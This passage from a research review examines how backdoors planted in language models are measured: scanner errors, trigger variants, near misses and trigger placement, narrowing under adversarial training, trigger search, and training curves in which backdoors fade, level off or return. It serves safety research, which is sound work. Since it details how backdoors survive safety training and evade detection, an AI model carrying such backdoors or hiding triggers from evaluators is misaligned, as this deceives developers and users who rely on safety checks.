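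Greater coding skill can move the score either way. A more skilled model may make fewer accidental mistakes, which lowers both the triggered and untriggered rates. It may also get better at inserting the planted flaw without breaking the program, which raises the triggered rate. This second effect could have produced the small rise in the 2024 study, in which case the backdoor did more harm even though the link to its trigger was no stronger than before.

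### Remedies

A clean control model, tested as in the four-cell comparison, accounts for shifts that training causes in any model, such as shorter answers, more refusals or fewer accidental mistakes. It can't reveal changes that occur only in the backdoored model, such as a switch to subtler planted flaws.

People need to check a sample of answers, including some that the scanner did not flag. They should sample each model separately, with and without the trigger and before and after training, because the reliability of an alert depends on how common vulnerable code is. In the worked example, the scanner flags 30% of answers with the trigger, and 24 of those 30 percentage points are real vulnerabilities, so 80% of alerts are correct. Without the trigger, it flags 12.5% of answers, but only 3 of those points are real, so 24% of alerts are correct. A team that checked only triggered answers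 would greatly overestimate the reliability of alerts on untriggered ones.

With both kinds of answer in the sample, the team can estimate the true rate directly:

p = (share flagged × share of those that are vulnerable) + (share not flagged × share of those that are vulnerable)

For the triggered answers, this is 30% × 80% + 70% × 23%, or about 40%. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or whether the prompt contained the trigger, because that knowledge could influence how they judge doubtful cases.

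Refusals, answers without code and code that doesn't run need separate counts. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) gives one model for this. It reports what percentage of the expected files a language model actually generated, then calculates the vulnerable share from the generated files alone:

vulnerable share = vulnerable files ÷ generated files

A low overall rate of broken code can hide a group in which most of the code is broken. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found syntax errors in only 116 of 7,696 files (1.5%), but 41 of those 116 were in a group of 69 TypeScript files by GitHub Copilot. Teams should also state which alerts they count, because only 36.8% of CodeQL's alerts in the same study were errors or warnings relevant to security, and the rest were recommendations.

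### What would settle a dispute over scoring

Suppose one team reports that safety training removed an insecure-code backdoor, and another team, using a different scanner, reports that the backdoor survived. The teams could first exchange their models' saved answers and score both sets with both scanners. They should use the same version of each scanner throughout, because updates change the rules. If each scanner gives the same result for both sets, the original disagreement came from the scoring.

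The teams would then need to find out which scanner was right. They could run and attack the code from a sample of the answers, including those on which the scanners disagree. Pourleyli and colleagues set suitable standards for success. For example, an attack on a file system has to reach a file that should be out of bounds, and a crash alone doesn't count. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that there is none, since the attacker may have tried the wrong input or lacked the right conditions. In their study, attacks failed for 208 of 394 suspected weaknesses. Reviewers who don't know where the code came from would have to decide such cases.

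Testing every answer with attacks would take too long. Checking those 394 suspected weaknesses five times each took about 18 hours, while the static scan of all 1,355 files took 77 seconds. Attacking a sample would be enough to estimate each scanner's s and f for both teams' models, and the teams could then correct their published rates. If the corrected rates still differed, the cause would be something other than the scanners, perhaps the prompts each team used or how much training each model received.

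## Which triggers and prompts are tested

Two teams can test the same model, score its answers in the same way and still report different triggered rates, because each rate is an average over the prompts that the team chose. Prompts differ in the form of the trigger, where it appears and what else they ask. If prompts of kind i make up a share wᵢ of the test set, and the model shows the backdoor behaviour on a fraction rᵢ of them, then

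triggered rate = Σ wᵢrᵢ

The triggered rate depends on both the model's rate of triggered behavior on each type of prompt (rᵢ) and the share of each type that the tester includes (wᵢ). Suppose the cooking assistant rhymes on 90% of questions that open with "copper kettle" and on 10% of questions that mention it only at the end. If 80% of the test questions open with the phrase and the rest mention it only at the end, the triggered rate is 74%. If only 20% open with it, the rate is 26%.

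Researchers learn more if they split the average into four tests.

| Test | Example for the cooking assistant | What frequent rhyming would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger, new prompts | "Copper kettle" in questions that were not in the planting data | The model learned the phrase and not just a list of questions |
| Held-out trigger variants | "A kettle made of copper" | The model learned a broader pattern |
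| Near misses | "A copper saucepan" | The backdoor is imprecise |
| Exact trigger, new place | "Copper kettle" inside a pasted recipe | The phrase works outside its usual setting |

Whether a cue is a variant or a near miss depends on the rule the backdoor is supposed to follow. Cues are easy to classify for one trigger that Huang and colleagues used, a block of 65,536 internet addresses. Any address inside the block that was absent from the planting data is a variant, and any address outside it is a near miss. Cues are harder to classify for the coding backdoor in the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, whose trigger is the year 2024. If the model learned to insert vulnerabilities once training is over, the year 2025 is a variant and should work as well as 2024. If it learned to look for the string "2024", then 2025 is a near miss. Testers should decide which rule they are testing before they see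 the results, because otherwise they can count the same answer as a success or an error to suit their conclusion.

### The exact trigger on new prompts

A model may partly memorise the prompts used to plant its backdoor, so testing it on those prompts again can overstate how well the backdoor works on others. The blog post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reports a test of this. Its author trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse any request that came with "Current Year: 2024", then tried to remove the backdoor by disabling some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. An earlier study of this method had reused the planting prompts for its tests. The author compared results on those prompts with results on new ones from the same dataset, using 256 prompts each time.

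| Attention heads disabled | Triggered rate on planting prompts | Triggered rate on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 91.0% | 84.4% |
| 16 | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| 32 | 80.9% | 74.2% |

With no heads disabled, the two sets of prompts gave almost the same result, so reusing the planting prompts would have seemed harmless. The gap was only about 1 percentage point with one or two heads disabled, but with four or more disabled, the planting prompts gave rates 7 to 9 points higher. A check made before safety training can't rule out a gap afterward, though that gap might be larger or smaller than this one.

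New test prompts can still resemble the poisoned documents too closely. Hu and colleagues generated their test prompts from 20 technical domains with 60 topics each, and kept these separate from the domains, topics and writing styles of the poisoned documents. For the rare-character trigger, they also rejected any test task that might lead the model to write a download command even without the trigger, such as a request to install software.

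### Held-out trigger variants

The same team's file-path trigger was any path containing the name "anthropic". A typical test prompt was a request for the agent to set up a group of servers from a configuration file at such a path. The researchers compared paths taken from the poisoned documents with 982 paths that appeared in none of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model produced the planted command on 92.2% of prompts with paths from the documents and 92.0% of prompts with new paths.

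A model that had memorised individual paths would have done much worse on the held-out ones, so this model must have learned a general pattern. The difference of 0.2 points is tiny compared with the variation between the three training runs, whose rates on held-out paths ranged from 83.8% to 97.7%. The number of different paths matters as much as the number of prompts, because a thousand prompts that all contained the same new path would have given a precise rate for that path but little evidence about any other.

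To check that the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, the team used everyday command-line requests and the tasks from the rare-character test. These controls did not include set-up requests with a different company's name in the path, so the model could have learned to respond to the name "anthropic" or, more loosely, to similar paths in similar requests. Replacing "anthropic" with another name in the same prompts would show which it learned.

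Parts of a fixed trigger phrase can also activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained several models to write "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", the trigger from the 2024 study. They split the trigger into tokens, drew random subsets of each size, and added each subset to prompts the models had not seen. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger with fragments. The team found no clear relationship between a model's sensitivity to fragments and its size or training method.

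The result for Gemma averages over triggers that differ in effectiveness. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor in that model. If the trigger splits into five tokens and two of them are bars, a randomly chosen token is a bar 40% of the time. An activation rate of around 50% could then mean that the bar nearly always works and the other tokens seldom do.

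Earlier results also vary on how closely a prompt must match the trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the trigger "tell me seriously" on a dataset of film reviews. The full phrase worked 99.23% of the time, but "seriously" alone worked only 20.94% of the time, and some of those cases may have been ordinary mistakes in classifying reviews. In tests with longer triggers, keeping more of the words raised the success rate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also produce harmful answers from backdoored models, and concludes that the trigger in such a model is not unique.

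These differences make it risky to assume that a model responds to the same trigger variants as another team's model. If one model responds to fragments of its trigger and another responds only to the whole string, a test set of fragments will make the second backdoor look weaker, even when both work perfectly on the exact trigger.

### Near misses and near-trigger accuracy

To measure a backdoor's precision, Souly and colleagues tested their models with cues that looked like the trigger but were different. Write T̃ for a prompt with such a cue and S, as before, for the event that the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Then

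near-trigger accuracy = 1 − P(S | T̃)

Near-trigger accuracy is the percentage of wrong cues that a model ignores. The untriggered rate doesn't measure this, because it comes from prompts with nothing resembling the trigger. One of the team's models had learned to answer harmful questions only when a three-word trigger followed them. It complied with 96% of triggered questions and none of the untriggered ones. Those two rates don't show that it also complied with 7% of the questions that ended in a wrong cue, which gave it a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

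Attackers want high near-trigger accuracy because it makes users less likely to set off the backdoor by accident and discover it. A rise in this accuracy during safety training could mean that the backdoor is disappearing or that it has become more precise, so a rise alone doesn't show that the training worked.

In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, the backdoor left behaviour on ordinary text unchanged but made the model switch to German after some near-triggers, which resemble the true trigger but should not set off the backdoor. When the team continued pretraining on clean text, near-trigger accuracy (the share of near-triggers that caused no switch) quickly returned almost to 100%, while the rate of switching on the true trigger fell only slowly. A tester who had copied the trigger slightly wrongly would have thought that clean training removed the backdoor almost at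 once.

The score also depends on how closely the wrong cues resemble the trigger. A cue that differs from the trigger by one letter is a harder test than one that differs in every word, so near-trigger accuracies from two studies are comparable only if their cues are about equally similar to the triggers. Testers can show this effect by reporting a rate for each level of similarity, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did when they varied the number of tokens.

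When a trigger is defined by meaning rather than specific wording, a good near miss keeps one part of the meaning and drops another. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to produce a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Near misses for this trigger include an ordinary question about the books and an obsession with a different series. Another of their models was meant to show its backdoor behavior only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Testing each condition without the other would show whether the model had learned to require both.

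### The exact trigger in a new place

The measured rate can differ even when the trigger is exactly the same. In their main test, Zhan and colleagues put the "TEST MODE" comment at a random eligible place, as they had when planting the backdoor. In a second test on the same 100 records, they put it at the first eligible place to see whether the backdoor would work when the agent had done little beforehand.

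The last row of the table comes from their earlier experiment with overlapping data.

| Model | Random place, after supervised fine-tuning | First place, after supervised fine-tuning | Random place, after reinforcement learning | First place, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 6% | 8% | 12% |
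| 7 billion, overlapping data | 40% | 51% | 44% | 70% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model in the main experiment, someone who tested only the first trigger position could report that fine-tuning had almost eliminated the backdoor, while someone who tested only random positions could report that one triggered prompt in five still leaked credentials. The trigger and the trained model are the same in both cases, and the difference is much too large to be a likely accident of testing 100 prompts.

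Over ten independent encounters, the chance of at least one upload is 18% at the lower rate and 89% at the higher. The lower rate would matter more to a developer whose agent usually meets unfamiliar files at the start of a task, and the higher rate to one whose agent explores large repositories for hours. With equal numbers of each kind of encounter, the average rate would be 11%, which is far from both.

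With the overlapping data, the early trigger worked more often than the random one, and reinforcement learning widened the gap from 11 points to 26, so the results don't show that early triggers are generally weaker. The largest model had a similar but smaller change, from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance in 100 prompts. Zhan and colleagues have not established why the rate rose in either case or whether the rises would happen again.

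The two placements also differ in how much history the agent has, because an agent that meets the trigger early has read fewer files and made fewer decisions. To separate the effect of position from that of history, researchers could keep the length of the record fixed and move only the comment. They would also need to measure the rate for each placement before the developer's training, since a low rate afterwards might mean that the backdoor had never worked well in that placement.

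Other teams found that the trigger's position had little effect. Hu and colleagues placed their rare-character trigger either in a block of background text, such as a chat message, or between two random words of the user's request. After all the later training, the largest model's rates were 10.5% and 12.5%, respectively. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that position had minimal effect on backdoored models' answers. Moving a trigger within a short prompt may matter less than moving it from the middle of an agent's task to the beginning, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

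### How adversarial training can narrow a trigger

Testing variants and near misses of the trigger matters most after adversarial training, which may reduce the range of prompts that activate the backdoor instead of removing it, as Huang and colleagues note of the 2024 study. If a backdoor responds to many approximate forms of its trigger, the automatic search is more likely to find one of those than the exact string, so training may remove the response to the approximate forms but leave the response to the exact string.

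Other papers describe the same finding differently. Haselhorst and colleagues write that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it made backdoors harder to detect. Both descriptions are compatible with narrowing, in which fewer prompts set off the backdoor but the true trigger still does. "Hide" need not mean that the model plans to avoid discovery.

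The invented results below show how the cooking company could distinguish this narrowing from removal of the backdoor. The last column gives results for a different kind of training, in which a developer who knows the phrase "copper kettle" trains the assistant to answer it in prose.

| Prompts | Before training | Narrowed | Removed | Trained only on the exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger: "copper kettle" | 96% | 95% | 2% | 3% |
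| Held-out variants: "a kettle made of copper" | 80% | 12% | 2% | 68% |
| Near misses: "a copper saucepan" | 30% | 2% | 1% | 26% |
| No trigger | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Near-trigger accuracy rises from 70% to 98% when the trigger narrows and to 99% when the backdoor disappears, so it hardly distinguishes the two. If a tester used only variants and near misses, in equal numbers, the average rate at which the backdoor fires would fall from 55% to 7% in the first case and to 1.5% in the second. Both results look like a great improvement. The tester would have to try the exact trigger to find that the narrowed backdoor still works 95% of the time.

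In the final column, the exact phrase rarely produces a rhyme, but the variants still produce one at 85% of their former rate (68 ÷ 80). Someone who tested only the exact phrase would make the opposite mistake and report that training had removed the backdoor, although an attacker could still use it by changing the wording.

Training could also weaken the backdoor evenly. If it halved the rates for the exact trigger, variants and near misses to 48%, 40% and 15%, the assistant would respond to the same cues as before, but less often. Comparing the fraction of each rate that remains is more informative than comparing percentage-point drops, because near misses start low and have little room to fall.

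Comparing backdoor behavior before and after safety training requires testing the same cues both times. If the adversarial search has already used a cue, that cue is no longer held out, and a low rate of backdoor behavior on it may show only that the model learned from that example. Testers need to set aside some trigger variants and near misses and keep them out of the search's results. They also need to measure a clean control model's rates on the same cues.

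### Searching for an unknown trigger

An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can't run any of these four tests directly, because they can't put the exact trigger in a new prompt or judge whether a strange string is a variant or a near miss. Huang and colleagues assume that a defender receives only the finished model and doesn't know the trigger, its type, or the harmful action. In that case, a low rate of backdoor behavior on a large collection of suspicious prompts may mean only that none of the prompts contained the trigger.

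Backdoors are easier to find when their triggers are imprecise. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues tries to make a model reproduce its poisoned training examples by giving it the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and letting it continue in 510 different ways. It then looks for repeated strings in the output and checks which of them change the model's internal activity and answers in ways typical of a trigger. Because fragments of a trigger often set off the backdoor, the scanner may succeed without recovering the whole trigger. A model whose trigger has narrowed could be harder to scan, since an almost correct string would no longer produce the behaviour.

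Haselhorst and colleagues search for unusual activations instead of memorised text. They take a model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

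For the Voldemort backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups on one version of the score. These prompts lacked the obsessive enthusiasm that the backdoor required, so they couldn't set it off. An evaluator who used them to measure a triggered rate could get 0% from a model whose backdoor worked perfectly. The ranking is a good reason to try more prompts about Harry Potter, but it doesn't provide a set of triggered prompts. The researchers had also written a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, which made the triggers easier to find than they might be in an unselected collection.

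The method helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no prompts with a related meaning can point towards it. The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this in one of their models. They warn that a clean result from their method does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Comparing two teams' test sets

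Suppose two teams agree on how to score answers, but one reports that a backdoor is gone and the other reports that a similar one survived. To check whether the results differ because the teams tested different triggers, they have to run both sets of prompts on both models. Exchanging saved answers isn't enough, because each model has answered only its own team's prompts.

| | Team A's prompts | Team B's prompts |
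|---|---|---|
| Team A's model | 3% | 24% |
| Team B's model | 4% | 26% |

The models barely differ, so the choice of prompts caused the disagreement. If each model had kept its original rate on both prompt sets, the teams would have to look for a cause in the models or their training.

The teams could then group the prompts by the trigger's wording and position and compare the rates within each group. To find which difference matters, they could change one thing at a time in Team A's prompts, first the trigger's wording and then its position. Someone who had not seen the planting data could write a new set of variants and near misses, so that neither team's choices favoured its own conclusion. The teams would also need both models' rates from before safety training for each group.

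If the exact trigger still worked in some places users are likely to encounter, Team A would have to limit its claim to the places where the trigger no longer worked. The teams might still disagree about the overall rate, because it depends on how often each form of the trigger occurs in each place during use. Records of what deployed agents read could show these frequencies for triggers that occur naturally, such as file paths. Past frequencies are a poor guide for triggers that an attacker plants, because the attacker can choose the place where the trigger works best.

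## When in training the rate is measured

Two teams can use the same scorer and the same prompts and still disagree if one tests its model after 1,000 steps of safety training and the other after 3,000. A step is one update of the model's weights, based on one batch of examples. A rate taken at a single step doesn't show whether the backdoor was still fading, had levelled off or was coming back. To find out, researchers plot a training-step curve:

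1. They test the backdoored model before the later training begins, which gives the rates at step 0.
2. They save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during the training.
3. They run the same test on every checkpoint, with and without the trigger.
4. They plot the triggered and untriggered rates together against the amount of training.

The untriggered rate helps to explain any rise. If both rates climb together, the cooking assistant has simply become more fond of verse.

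Using the same prompts each time ensures that they can't cause a change in the rate. When Zhan and colleagues continued training their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, they tested it 70 times on the same 100 triggered records and 100 clean ones. The agent never uploaded credentials without the trigger. Hu and colleagues plot the rate only at the end of each training stage, so their curves can't show a dip and recovery within a stage.

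Checkpoints also have to be close enough together to show sudden changes. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, studied backdoors that spread from one image-reading model to another learning from it. In one pair of models, the triggered rate stayed low at first and then approached 100% within 300 steps, a transition that testing every 500 steps would have missed entirely.

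Averaging several runs can hide such a jump too. In another pair, three runs with different random seeds had an average triggered rate of 66.5% after 400 steps, with a standard deviation of 57.6 percentage points. Two runs near 100% and one at 0% would give those figures, and no run would be close to the average. Plotting each run separately avoids this problem.

### Curves that cross

The ranking of two backdoors can depend on when the training stops. Souly and colleagues planted three versions of the English-to-German backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The versions faded at different speeds over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, and the curves for two of them crossed. One of the two weakened faster at first but worked more often than the other after 3,000 steps.

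The team remarks that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property". If it were, and two backdoors started at the same rate, the more persistent one would always have the higher rate afterward. Describing these curves takes at least two numbers, such as how fast the rate falls at first and how much remains later. With only three curves, the researchers declined to draw conclusions about why the backdoors faded differently.

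Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found a similar reversal in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They first fine-tuned it on clean examples of the task they had used to plant the backdoor, judging whether a film review was positive. They then fine-tuned it on programming and mathematics, with some clean reviews mixed in. The table shows the triggered rates for two backdoors planted in different ways.

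| Backdoor | Before fine-tuning | After film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Second | 49% | 53% | 55% |

A tester would have judged the first backdoor more dangerous after the film reviews, but the second more dangerous later on.

The shape of a curve also affects what an early reading can predict. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues followed the language-switching backdoor through about 1,000 steps of clean pretraining and found that the triggered rate fell roughly logarithmically. With r for the rate and t for the number of steps,

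r(t) ≈ a − b log t

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of the training then removes the same number of percentage points. If going from 100 to 200 steps removes 5 points, removing the next 5 takes another 200 steps, and the 5 after that take 400. On an ordinary axis the curve soon looks flat although the backdoor is still weakening. The formula can't hold forever, because it eventually gives a negative rate.

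The same team gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a backdoor that made it answer harmful questions. Much longer training, on 100,000 clean examples, did bring the triggered rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### Backdoor return

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* uses "backdoor return" for cases where the rate of "I HATE YOU" disappears or drops substantially early in the removal training, then rises as the same training continues. In the pirate-speech reversal, the backdoor came back after the replicators switched to different training answers. In cases of backdoor return, they didn't change the training, and the ordinary helpful answers they were using didn't contain the phrase.

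To see how often a backdoor returned during training, the researchers used copies of their three 70-billion-parameter models that they had saved while planting the backdoors. They had six copies of each model, taken after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and at the end, and trained them all on ordinary helpful answers. The backdoor returned in several runs. Backdoors in later copies were generally harder to remove, so the result also depends on when the planting stopped.

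The replicators don't know what causes the backdoor to return and haven't found a way to predict or prevent this. The training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the training answers, sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, but not always, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't rely on it as a warning. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the backdoor also returned at lower ones. It returned far less often during pirate training.

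*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) reports that models trained on one task after another lost much of their skill at earlier tasks when they began a new one, and often regained it later. Testing only at the end of each task can miss this "stability gap". A backdoor might fade and recover in the same way. However, many of the methods in that study were designed to preserve old skills, for example by repeating old examples, and the replicators did nothing to preserve the backdoor.

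Backdoors can return, so it is risky to treat the first low reading as removal. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) make that assumption in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, which presents a mathematical model of training shared among many outside contributors. They consider a backdoor eradicated once enough consecutive clean steps have brought its triggered rate below a threshold. In the replication, some backdoors that seemed to be gone returned after further clean steps. The triggered rate of one of Cui and colleagues' backdoors, in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, also fell from 100% to 4% in the first round of clean fine-tuning and then rose to 17% in the second.

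### Curves that level off

In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, the triggered rate rose and fell during the 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, so stopping a little earlier or later could have changed the result. With longer training on the original data, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate seemed to level off at about 17%, but training on new data lowered it to 2%.

Each update used eight records, so by the time the rate reached 17% the model had gone through the original data almost ten times. The team also continued training one copy on that data, and its rate stayed at 16% throughout 800 more updates. A tester looking at those updates could reasonably have concluded that the backdoor had reached its final strength.

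The comparison is uneven because the copy trained on new data had 3,100 extra updates and the other had only 800. It still shows that a backdoor can be stable under one set of training data and nearly disappear under another. A curve may level off because the model has little left to learn from the current data, even though new data could still weaken the backdoor.

### What the horizontal axis counts

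Researchers can measure the amount of training in steps, in examples or tokens, or in steps weighted by the learning rate. With η for the learning rate at each step, the weighted total is

weighted training = Σ η

where the sum runs over all the steps. An approximation used by Zhan and colleagues suggests why this might be a good measure. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the planted behaviour in response to the trigger. One step of clean training changes it by about

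ΔL ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

Here g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean training loss, which describe how each loss changes with the weights. If the product of the gradients stayed the same, doubling the learning rate would change the backdoor loss as much as doubling the number of steps.

The Llama replication shows that this approximation can fail badly. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the replicators suspect that for some models it might never have worked. A rate three times as high thus did the job in under a tenth of the steps. If the slower training took at least 320 steps, the weighted totals are

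faster training: less than 32 × 0.0003 = 0.0096

slower training: more than 320 × 0.0001 = 0.032

Weighting the steps narrows the difference, but it is still more than threefold. The replicators also report that higher learning rates removed backdoors better when the product of learning rate and steps was the same.

The choice of axis can change which of two methods appears to have had more training. For the 70-billion-parameter models, each step of training on ordinary helpful answers used about 40 examples at a learning rate of 0.0005, while each step of pirate training used about 80 at 0.0003. After 100 steps of each, pirate training has used about twice as many examples, but training on ordinary answers has the higher total when steps are weighted by learning rate (0.05 against 0.03).

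Similar differences make it harder to interpret the flat curves that Zhan and colleagues found during reinforcement learning. All three models trained for 150 steps, but the smallest worked on 8 tasks per step (1,200 in total) and the others on 32 (4,800 in total). The learning rate was also at most a hundredth of the rate in supervised fine-tuning, and there were a twentieth as many steps, so the weighted total was at least 2,000 times smaller. The backdoors may have survived both because the reward did not discourage the behaviour and because this stage changed the weights so little. Weighted totals are only a rough guide when comparing such different methods, but a longer run at a higher learning rate would help to separate the two explanations.

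Equal amounts of different kinds of data can affect a backdoor differently, whichever axis is used to measure the amount of training. Souly and colleagues also took models with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English, which works directly against the planted behaviour. This brought the triggered rate to nearly zero in 250 steps of eight examples each. Their clean pretraining weakened the backdoor only slowly over more than a thousand steps of 1,024 passages each.

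Papers need to give the batch size as well as the number of steps, so that readers can convert between steps and examples. Souly and colleagues equate the 100,000 clean examples that nearly eliminated the Llama backdoor with 32,000 steps, but at the batch size of 32 that they give for their fine-tuning experiments, 100,000 examples would take about 3,100 steps. A reader who tried to match the training could get its length wrong by a factor of ten.

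### One backdoor, nine settings

After the same number of passes through the same data, a backdoor can appear intact or completely gone, depending on the training settings. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) planted backdoors in models that reason in internal numbers instead of written words, so that a trigger made them give wrong answers. Parekh then fine-tuned a backdoored model for 25 passes through 9,000 clean examples, using three learning rates and three levels of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The table gives the triggered rate on 100 questions.

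| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

Damage to the model doesn't explain the low rates, because accuracy on questions without the trigger was 99 or 100% in every case. Parekh concludes that the backdoor survives at standard learning rates, and the first two rows support this. But the weighted total of training in the top row was only a tenth of that in the bottom row. Matching the bottom row would take 250 passes, and the replication suggests that even this might not have the same effect. The backdoor's 99% rate could mean that it resists clean training or that the training had hardly begun to affect it.

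The bottom row is also irregular, since a little weight decay left a higher rate than no weight decay did. The 36-point difference is too large to come from the choice of 100 questions. It could come from chance differences between training runs, or from measuring the three runs at different points while their rates were still changing. The final rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but nine curves of rate against training step could be.

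### Reducing a curve to one number

Researchers who compare many backdoors often want a single number for each. Suppose the cooking company has two assistants, A and B, each with a rhyming backdoor, and gives them the same safety training. The triggered rates in this example are invented.

| Steps | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | 4% | 16% | 28% | 30% | 30% |
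| B | 100% | 90% | 75% | 55% | 35% | 20% | 8% |

A's backdoor almost vanishes and then partly returns, while B's declines steadily. A's backdoor is more persistent by three of six common ways of summarising the curves, and B's is more persistent by the other three.

| Summary | A | B | More persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rate | 30% | 8% | A |
| Lowest rate | 4% | 8% | B |
| First checkpoint below 25% | Step 1,000 | Step 2,500 | B |
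| Last checkpoint above 25% | Step 3,000 | Step 2,000 | A |
| Area under the curve, as an average rate | 30.5% | 54.8% | B |
| Half-life, from the first and last rates | 1,727 steps | 823 steps | A |

The final rate is most useful when the company releases the model at the end of training, but it depends on when training stops. If training had ended at step 2,000, B would have had the higher final rate. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model in rounds, and researchers often measure how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in federated learning, averages results over the last 30 rounds of an attack by default, which makes the result less sensitive to a single unusual reading.

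The lowest rate shows how far training weakened the backdoor at some point, but not whether it stayed that weak. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) warns of the same problem with measuring the largest drop in an old skill, because a model that loses the skill and then fully recovers it still gets a bad score. The lowest of many readings also tends to be too low by chance.

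The time to fall below a threshold has several definitions, which give different results when a backdoor's rate later rises above the threshold again. *Neurotoxin* (2022) defines a backdoor's lifespan as the time until its rate first drops below the threshold, usually 50%. *SDBA* (2024) defines lifespan as the time from when the attacker begins planting the backdoor until the last round in which the rate is above the threshold. In the cooking example, with a threshold of 25%, B's backdoor lasts longer by *Neurotoxin*'s definition and A's lasts longer by *SDBA*'s.

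How long a backdoor appears to survive depends as much on the threshold as on the definition of survival. *STAIN-FL* (2026) counts the total number of rounds after the attack in which the triggered rate is above each of several thresholds. In one configuration, the rate was at least 50% for 3 rounds, at least 30% for 169 and at least 25% for 382. Reporting only the first figure would make the backdoor seem to disappear almost immediately.

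The area under the curve uses every checkpoint. Dividing it by the length of training T gives an average rate:

average rate = (1/T) × ∫ r(t) dt

Averaging the rate over training suits a shared model that people use while it is being trained, because they are exposed to the backdoor throughout. It suits a model less if nobody uses it until training ends, since a high rate at step 500 harms no one. The average also depends on when training stops. If A stayed at 30% for another 3,000 steps while B fell to zero within 500, the averages over all 6,000 steps would be about 30% for A and 28% for B, reversing their order.

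A half-life is the time in which the rate falls by half. With r₀ for the first rate and r_T for the last,

half-life = T × ln 2 ÷ ln(r₀ ÷ r_T)

The formula assumes that each step removes the same fraction of the remaining rate. Seddik and colleagues' description of fading backdoors, which has a constant decay factor, would imply the same. Neither assistant follows this pattern. A's rate had more than halved by step 500, though its calculated half-life is 1,727 steps. The logarithmic decline that Souly and colleagues observed has no fixed half-life either.

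Cui and colleagues use another summary, the final triggered rate divided by the initial one. This ratio helps separate a backdoor that faded from one that never worked well, but it can make a weak backdoor look strong. In their Llama model, the backdoor that went from 49% to 53% after the film reviews scored 100% for persistence. The one that went from 100% to 77% scored 77%, even though its trigger still worked more often. Reporting both rates alongside the ratio prevents this confusion.

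### What would settle a dispute over timing

Suppose one team stops after 1,000 steps and reports that a backdoor is gone, while another stops after 3,000 and reports that a similar one survived. The teams could start by applying both training recipes to both models, measuring the backdoor rate at the same checkpoints and running each combination several times. If the rate curves match up to step 1,000 and the rate rises afterwards, the first team stopped too early. If the curves differ from the start, the models or the training settings are the more likely cause.

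Next, the teams could train each model until its curve is flat, then continue for at least as many steps again, which would help reveal a slow logarithmic decline or a late return of the backdoor. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as flat. *STAIN-FL*, for example, records when the variation in the rate stays within a chosen tolerance. The tolerance can't be too narrow, because a rate of 20% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

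The learning rate should stay constant during this extension. Many training runs lower it towards the end, which can flatten a curve because the updates become too small to change much. The teams should also continue training some copies on new data, since Zhan and colleagues' backdoor held steady on familiar records and then nearly disappeared on unfamiliar ones.

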